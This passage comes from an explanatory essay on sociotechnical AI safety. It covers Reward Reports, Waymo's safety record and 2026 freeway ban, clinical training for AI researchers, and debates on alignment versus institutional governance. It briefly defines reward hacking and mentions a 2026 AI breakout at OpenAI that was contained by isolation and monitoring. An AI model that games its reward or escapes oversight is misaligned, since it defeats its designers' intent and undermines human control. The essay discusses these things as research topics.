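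Choosing a reward creates a risk of reward hacking, in which a system satisfies the formula but defeats its purpose. A car that earned reward only for avoiding collisions could stay parked. When several systems train in one environment, Goodhart's law can also apply, meaning that a measure stops working once others react to it. Gilbert and colleagues cite the 2010 "flash crash" as an example, in which trading programs reacted to one another and briefly wiped out a trillion dollars of market value.

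A designer also has to decide which information a car will ignore, and the white paper's main transport argument starts from this choice. At a four-way stop, a car might track only its distance from other vehicles and ignore a pedestrian's gaze, a driver's wave or a horn. It would learn faster, but it would model some road users poorly. One such car would be a nuisance, but if a single company's fleet covered a city, officials might start to redesign streets and rules around its sensors. Gilbert and colleagues call this regulatory capture. They quote Andrew Ng, then on the board of a self-driving company, who proposed working with government to "ask people to be lawful and considerate" rather than building cars that could handle someone on a pogo stick. Jaywalking offers a precedent, since pedestrians largely gave up the street to cars a century ago. Gilbert and colleagues conclude that such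 a fleet would in effect privatise the roads.

The argument depends more on the company's size than on reinforcement learning. A large enough fleet with hand-written rules would have the same power. With reinforcement learning, though, even the company may not know which burdens its cars have shifted onto other people. Gilbert and colleagues would let courts and regulators use existing law, for example by treating a large fleet as a common carrier that owes everyone equal access. But a court can't judge what a fleet is optimising unless somebody has documented it.

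### A report on one freeway exit

Developers already commonly used datasheets, which describe how a dataset was collected, and model cards, which describe what a trained model is for and how well it performs. Neither explains why the designers chose to optimise one thing rather than another, or records what happens after release. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) developed the white paper's alternative, a Reward Report that designers start before deployment and keep revising.

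Their fullest example is imaginary. California's transport department, Caltrans, uses a controller to smooth stop-and-go traffic where drivers leave State Route 24 for Telegraph Avenue, near the border of Oakland and Berkeley. Its designers trained the controller in Project Flow, a real traffic simulator. The report has six parts:

1. System details record who built the controller (the Project Flow team), who runs it (Caltrans), and when it started (January 2021).
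2. Optimisation intent covers the goal, the quantities in the reward, known failures, and "oversight metrics" that officials watch but don't reward, such as vehicles per hour.
3. The institutional interface names the agencies and groups involved and explains how they can object. Oakland and Berkeley can challenge the controller's performance every six weeks.
4. Implementation gives the engineering details. The controller recommends speeds and lanes to automated cars that subscribe to it, and the cars don't have to obey.
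5. Evaluation describes the tests, which began on a simulated ring road, and the standard to beat, which is traffic as it was before the controller.
6. System maintenance sets the dates for review, lists events that force an early one, such as a collision or near miss, and keeps a log of changes.

The second part includes the reward itself:

reward = 25 − |25 − v| − 0.1 × (sum over subscribed cars of max(1 − h, 0))

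Here v is the overall speed of traffic in metres per second, and h is a car's distance in seconds from the vehicle ahead. The first 25 rewards the controller for every step without a collision, since a collision ends the simulation. The rest of the formula penalises the controller when traffic departs from 25 metres per second and when cars follow less than a second behind the vehicle ahead. Because the formula is written down, anyone can work out how it trades speed against distance. Ten cars each following half a second too closely lowers the reward by 0.5, which traffic below 25 metres per second can offset by going half a metre per second faster, and a city engineer might well object to that trade-off.

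A Reward Report differs from the older documents mainly in its log. In February 2021 the designers extend the modelled stretch of road from 500 to 800 metres, because real traffic isn't improving as much as the simulation predicted. In April, Caltrans notices that the controller is holding back traffic around diesel vehicles. There are no extra accidents or complaints, so officials add diesel traffic to the oversight metrics and change nothing else. In May they note that fewer diesel vehicles are using the exit. In June, residents of neighbouring Emeryville complain about noise and fumes from diesel vehicles on their streets. Officials go back through the log, connect the complaints to the drop in diesel traffic at the exit, and set up a task force.

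A report like this is good at exposing a framing error. The people of Emeryville were not in the model or the reward, and their city was not represented at the meetings held every six weeks, but the list of affected groups now includes them. The report also helps with portability, since it belongs to one deployment and records where the assumptions came from. Another city could see that the simulated drivers match 2019 data from this stretch of road. The report is less useful for ripple effects. Officials had the warning sign in April and again in May but understood it only after residents complained. The report addresses formalism by putting the formula next to a plain statement of the goal, so readers can see where the two differ, but it doesn't establish how much quiet a faster exit is worth.

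The template is weakest on solutionism. Designers must justify using a learning system, but the alternatives the template suggests are static models and hand-designed rules, not a bus lane or leaving the exit alone. In the Emeryville episode, officials consider retraining the controller or passing a city ordinance to restrict diesel vehicles on Emeryville's residential streets, but they don't consider switching the controller off. The ordinance would change the law to suit the machine, which is close to what the white paper warned against.

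A report could include that question, but the answer could be blank. The report for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022, includes questions about which outputs would make its designers take it offline and who could veto its operation. As of January 2023, Meta's team had not specified what would prompt an updated report or a retraining.

Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues also wrote reports for MovieLens, a film recommender that has run since 1997, and MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. They based the MovieLens report on the system's published history and the MuZero report on public information, and they entered "N/A" for MuZero's log. Meta's designers helped with the BlenderBot report, so it is the closest of the four examples to real adoption. The researchers also opened a public repository where volunteers could contribute reports. But in none of the examples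 in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* did the organisation running a system keep its own report up to date over several versions. The case for the log therefore depends on an episode the researchers invented to show it working.

### Waymo's record and the freeway ban

Automated taxis now provide evidence that the 2020 critique lacked. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports Waymo's results for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

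This counts heavily in favour of narrow safety engineering. Engineers greatly reduced the danger they set out to reduce, without anyone first having to settle the future of transport. Andrus and colleagues never predicted that automated cars would crash more than human drivers do, though a reader could easily come away from their paper expecting it. Their complaint is about congestion, road design and the dominance of the car, which crash rates don't measure.

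Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so the total includes miles driven by earlier versions. A public log of which version drove which miles would help, and that kind of record belongs in a Reward Report. The total may also be a poor guide to freeway driving, because Waymo did not offer passengers freeway trips in California until November 2025.

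On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Six days earlier, three of them had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Similar problems in May had already led to a restriction and a round of corrections. Waymo said the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

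A construction closure is a temporary rule made by a road crew. Gilbert and colleagues had written in the white paper that people on the road amend traffic rules in real time, which makes traffic hard to optimise. The ban fits their account, but it also fits a more ordinary one, in which the software recognises closures badly and engineers will eventually fix it. The corrections after May didn't work, but this is only weak evidence for the first account, since ordinary bugs often remain after a first repair.

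The ban is consistent with the crash record. A car that drives through a closure and hits nobody adds miles but no crashes, so it slightly lowers the company's crash rate. That rate counts harm that has already happened, while the regulator was judging what might happen next to a road crew. This is a modest example of the formalism trap, because "safe" covers both past harm and future risk, and the crash rate measures only the first.

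A Reward Report revised after May could have made entry into a closed lane an oversight metric and a trigger for review, but the power to take the cars off the freeway lay with the department, because Waymo needs its permit. To return, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. Meeting those conditions would not require anyone to decide how much of California's transport should consist of cars.

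## Clinical training for AI researchers and the paper's reception

Learning the five traps will probably make researchers more careful, but Andrus and colleagues doubt that caution alone is enough to determine which uses of AI are appropriate. They propose training AI researchers more like doctors and lawyers, by having them work for real clients under supervision.

### Learning from clients

Andrus and colleagues aim the proposal at graduate students because these students teach the next generation of engineers and advance new research areas, and because many will later make decisions at technology companies. In 2020, universities also offered most of their courses on ethics in computing to undergraduates, so graduate students missed most of the existing teaching.

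Andrus and colleagues argue that offering the same courses to graduates would not be enough, because nobody can list a system's social risks in a syllabus before someone has investigated the setting where people will use it. Students would have to spend time in that setting and come to know it as the people there do. In a clinic, they would consult with clients over a long period and provide them with a service while professors supervised.

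Researchers in clinical training would practise drawing a bounding box and explaining it to the people affected by the result. They would also learn to contest a frame or give it up. Andrus and colleagues call this skill the "clinician's eye" and connect it with legal responsibility. Other expert professions have standards of liability, but nobody has settled what makes someone an AI expert or who is responsible when a system fails. Courts can't easily enforce standards that no established profession supports.

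The proposal takes up only a few paragraphs. Andrus and colleagues report no trial, and they leave the study of clinics in computer science education to future work. They don't say who the clients would be, how long students would stay with them or how anyone would assess the results. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* lists professional training, datasets, models and organisational processes as places where people can reduce AI risk, but it recommends training only in general terms and reports no results from a programme. So there is no evidence yet that clinic students would foresee risks better than students who took a good course.

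### Choosing the client

The objections in this part are analysis, and no published critic seems to have raised them.

A law student in a clinic usually owes loyalty to one client, but a pretrial risk score affects several parties who want different things. If the client is the county court, students will learn what judges and administrators need but will meet defendants mainly as cases. If it is the public defender, they will learn how the score harms people in jail but less about why judges worry about releasing someone. The choice of client therefore draws a bounding box around the problem before the students arrive. A university could partly correct for this by having two teams work with different clients on the same tool and compare notes.

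A clinic also suits some dangers better than others. Fairness researchers could work with a court, and autonomy researchers with a transport department. Researchers who worry about extinction are mostly concerned with systems that don't exist yet and so have no users to consult. Their students could join a regulator or a safety team at an AI company and learn how people there decide to release a model. That would be useful, but their client would be the regulator or the company rather than the wider public at risk.

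Clinical training would also need supervisors. Medical students learn from practising doctors, but according to the paper, few AI researchers have the experience that the clinic is meant to teach. The first supervisors would therefore have to include social scientists, lawyers or members of the client's staff.

### Few direct responses

There is little direct evidence that the paper influenced other researchers. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Gilbert worked, posted a notice, *Tom Gilbert Published in IEEE ISTAS20* (2021), which reproduces the abstract without comment. Dean and colleagues cite the paper, but they are four of its five authors. *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2025), by De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues, a group mostly at Delft University of Technology, cites it twice, both times only to support the point that disciplines work in silos. There seems to be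 no sustained published reply from safety researchers or anyone else. A full citation count might reveal wider use.

The traps have spread further, but readers know them from the 2019 paper by Selbst and colleagues. In July 2024 the research institute Data & Society published *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach*, a list of ten readings. Although the list is about AI safety, it includes the 2019 paper and leaves out the 2020 one. De Troya and colleagues also credit the traps to Selbst's group. The popularity of the traps is therefore no evidence that people took up the extension to safety and autonomy, or the idea of a clinic.

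### A tender for a job-matching system

"Misabstraction" applies this kind of criticism to a real document. De Troya and colleagues define a misabstraction as a representation that omits critical context and causes problems when people use the resulting design. They build mainly on the 2019 paper and divide its sociotechnical frame into three. The operational frame covers the people who use a tool, the organisational frame covers matters such as management and complaints, and the institutional frame covers laws and norms.

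De Troya and colleagues studied a tender from the UWV, the Dutch public employment service, for software to match jobseekers with vacancies by skill. They analysed the six of its 17 documents that set out the system's requirements. In each frame, they looked for a missing factor and asked how its absence would make the designers' picture differ from the workplace, and what might go wrong as a result.

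| Frame | What the tender left out | What could follow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithmic | A measure of performance or a minimum standard, overall or by group | A supplier delivers poor matches, or worse ones for some groups, and still meets the requirements |
| Operational | A clear way for caseworkers to see why the system made a match | Caseworkers can't give useful feedback, and developers mistake their silence for approval |
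| Organisational | A complaints procedure for jobseekers | People who get bad recommendations struggle to object |
| Institutional | Any reference to non-discrimination law | Nobody has to audit the system for bias |

The consequences can spread from one frame to another. If the tender doesn't mention discrimination law, the supplier has no contractual reason to look for bias, and a jobseeker may later miss suitable vacancies without knowing why. De Troya and colleagues call a record of this chain a "sociotechnical stack trace", after the list of steps that programmers use to find where an error began.

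This is evidence about a specification, not about harm, since nobody had built the system yet. Some of the missing pieces may exist elsewhere. De Troya and colleagues accept that the UWV may already have a complaints channel, and discrimination law applies whether or not a tender mentions it. But the UWV knew how to put social requirements into a contract, since it wrote detailed ones for privacy and security that cited specific articles of data protection law.

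The tender also shows how little the 2019 advice to include at least one social element can achieve. It included several, such as privacy law and feedback from caseworkers, but still left out discrimination. De Troya and colleagues concede that their own method won't necessarily reveal every important factor. They knew to look for discrimination because earlier researchers had documented it in hiring software. There may be no such research on a new kind of system, and a clinic might help in that case. Before anyone wrote the tender, students could have spent a few months with UWV caseworkers and found out what the caseworkers need to know about a match.

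### Safety and fairness researchers in one room

Andrus and colleagues complained that researchers in the three fields rarely talk to one another. In November 2023 Stanford held a two-day workshop for safety researchers and researchers who study fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. The workshop report, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024), doesn't mention the 2020 paper. Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, spoke at the workshop about the assumptions behind learning from human feedback. The event resembles what the paper called for, but nothing in the report suggests that the paper led to it.

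The most interesting argument came from Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had led the work on the alignment game that Andrus and colleagues criticised. He and Simon Zhuang had proved that, under mild assumptions, a system that optimises only some of the things a person cares about eventually makes that person's situation arbitrarily bad. It does this by taking value from whatever its objective omits.

Suppose job-matching software can divide 10 points between good pay and a short commute, and a jobseeker's satisfaction is the pay points multiplied by the commute points. An even split gives a satisfaction of 5 × 5 = 25. Software that optimises only pay will put all 10 points there, which gives 10 × 0 = 0.

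At the workshop, Hadfield-Menell offered a second interpretation of the mathematics, in which each feature matters to a different person. In the example, suppose one jobseeker cares only about pay and another only about the commute. The second starts with 5 points and ends with none. Valenzuela and Harding stress that the excluded person ends up worse off than before, rather than only missing the benefits. Audience members pointed out that the proof treats the features as independent. If better-paid jobs also tended to be nearby, the second jobseeker might gain as well.

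This is close to a mathematical version of the framing trap, and it came from inside technical AI safety. It weakens the charge that formal work can't represent social exclusion. The proof can't show who is missing from a particular system, though, so somebody still has to find out.

Two AI companies have tried basing rules for language models on public input. Researchers at Google DeepMind held focus groups with members of four groups that they considered marginalised in the United States: women, African Americans, Southeast Asian Americans and Latinos. The rules they drew from these discussions differed in important ways from rules that developers had written. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. A model trained on the public's principles performed as well as one trained on Anthropic's own and showed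 slightly less bias on a standard test.

So asking the public can change the rules without making the model less capable, but it is less clear whether this settles whose rules the model should follow. Anthropic's project kept only principles with enough support, and participants at the workshop worried that this favours majorities. They also asked whether a private company should run such a process. Neither project was much like a clinic, since the developers chose the questions and the participants, unlike a clinic's clients, could not ask for something else.

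At the same workshop, Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the AI safety community, described how it sustains itself through online forums, research, prizes and forecasts. The 2020 paper had praised forecasting as a way for the field to examine its own assumptions. According to Valenzuela and Harding, Ahmed argued that forecasts also motivate safety research and help recruit people to it. Forecasts could do both, but one that attracts recruits is a less neutral check on the field's beliefs.

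### What "sociotechnical" now means

The word "sociotechnical" is older than AI safety. Eric Trist, Fred Emery and other researchers at London's Tavistock Institute coined it after mine owners asked them why miners were resisting new machinery that seemed safer and more efficient. The miners valued working in small teams, and their communities had grown up around that way of working. The researchers needed a term for a problem that was both social and technical.

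Mehrotra, De Winkel and colleagues (2025), in *The Sociotechnical Turn in AI Governance*, argue that "sociotechnical AI" now means too many things, and call the term "simultaneously ubiquitous and hollow". Roel Dobbe, one of the group, also worked on "Misabstraction" and the "hard choices" argument. A database search in October 2024 gave them 1,525 articles to screen, and their preliminary review describes three kinds of use. Some writers use the word instrumentally, to make a technical product look responsible or compliant. Others try to change how people build and deploy AI, for example through participatory design or better documentation. A third group uses it to criticise the power relations behind AI. Mehrotra and colleagues don't yet report how many articles fall into each group, so the review doesn't show that the instrumental use is the most common.

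Mehrotra and colleagues cite the authors' 2021 follow-up but not the 2020 paper, though Mehrotra and colleagues' categories fit the 2020 paper fairly well. Its analysis of the three fields is critical, and its clinic is a plan for changing practice that nobody has reported carrying out. The five questions could easily end up in the first category, because a company could answer them quickly, file the answers and change nothing. This is presumably why Andrus and colleagues call the questions only a first step.

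The study of disasters raises a more serious difficulty for the clinic. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, draw lessons for AI from accidents such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. (AUC is a common measure of how well a model tells two classes apart.) Like the 2020 paper, they want to treat social and organisational dynamics as engineering concerns, though that doesn't make their article an extension of it. They argue that people knew the hazards beforehand, and that social, political and economic pressures kept them from acting. If that is the usual pattern, training researchers to anticipate risk addresses the smaller part of the problem. A graduate who is excellent at spotting risks may still be under pressure from a manager to meet a launch date. Kroll and colleagues do call for better risk perception, but at the level of the organisation,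 along with records of who was responsible for each requirement.

### The case for technical control

Safety researchers have not answered the 2020 paper directly, but one did answer a similar critique. In March 2025, Casper argued in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* that the field pays too much attention to alignment. He wrote that alignment is enough for safety only if no catastrophe arises from interactions among many systems and institutions, and if the people who control AI are reliably benevolent and responsible. He compared AI with nuclear technology, which does what its users want but still endangers the world because of what they might want. He would put government capacity, transparency and disaster preparedness first. One of his epigraphs comes from Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz.

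A technical alignment researcher objected in the comments that solving alignment is necessary, even though hardly anyone in the field thinks it would be sufficient. Without a solution, the researcher wrote, people will eventually have a recipe for powerful systems that don't care whether humans live or die. Running the recipe will be profitable, and more and more people will get hold of it. The researcher compared the situation to laboratories that study dangerous viruses in weak containment. Better containment is still worth inventing even though those laboratories are careless. One group should develop it, another should get laboratories to use it, and a third can argue against doing the research at all.

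This is a good argument, and it shows that any purely institutional programme has a gap. A regulator can require a developer to keep a system under control only if somebody knows how to do that. Otherwise the regulator can only ban the system, and the ban may not last.

Casper answered that he doesn't oppose alignment research. He thinks it more likely than not that existing methods are already good enough, and that companies therefore put more effort into them than their usefulness justifies. He added that progress on alignment can speed up AI development and make misuse more dangerous.

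Casper and the alignment researcher disagree less about logic than about the current situation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adequate control methods exist with probability 0.8 and that developers would use them with probability 0.3. If the two are independent, the chance of having both is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. Raising the second probability by 0.1 adds 0.08, while raising the first by the same amount adds only 0.03. If the starting figures were swapped, technical work would help more. Casper believes something like the first version, and the alignment researcher something like the second. Later events support the researcher on this point, including the 2026 breakout at OpenAI and the company's continued reliance on isolation and monitoring. Casper's worry about speed is harder to dismiss, because better methods could encourage developers to move faster and take less care, so the two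 probabilities may not be independent.

Another commenter rejected the word "neverending", arguing that systems much smarter than people will transform institutions within a few decades and make most of today's coordination problems obsolete. Casper replied that he doesn't expect normal human institutions to lose control in that way, and that people can easily use such a belief to justify harmful actions. Someone who shares the commenter's forecast has much less reason to spend years building clinics and regulators.

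Some safety researchers had already accepted much of the institutional case. David Krueger (2023), in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, told an audience of colleagues that alignment alone is not a solution, because safety is expensive and a developer who takes a risk with everyone's lives bears only a small share of it. He described a "ditch of danger", in which partial technical success could increase the danger for a while. Nobody wants to deploy a badly aligned system, but as alignment improves, the system becomes useful and profitable well before anyone has grounds to trust it.

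Krueger also said that people may have to forgo AI to a significant extent for a long time. The warning about the solutionism trap is supposed to keep that option open, and Dean and colleagues had associated the option with fairness research. He thought that researchers in fairness and AI ethics had much of the expertise that governance needs, and that as far as he could tell nobody in his own community understood theirs very well.
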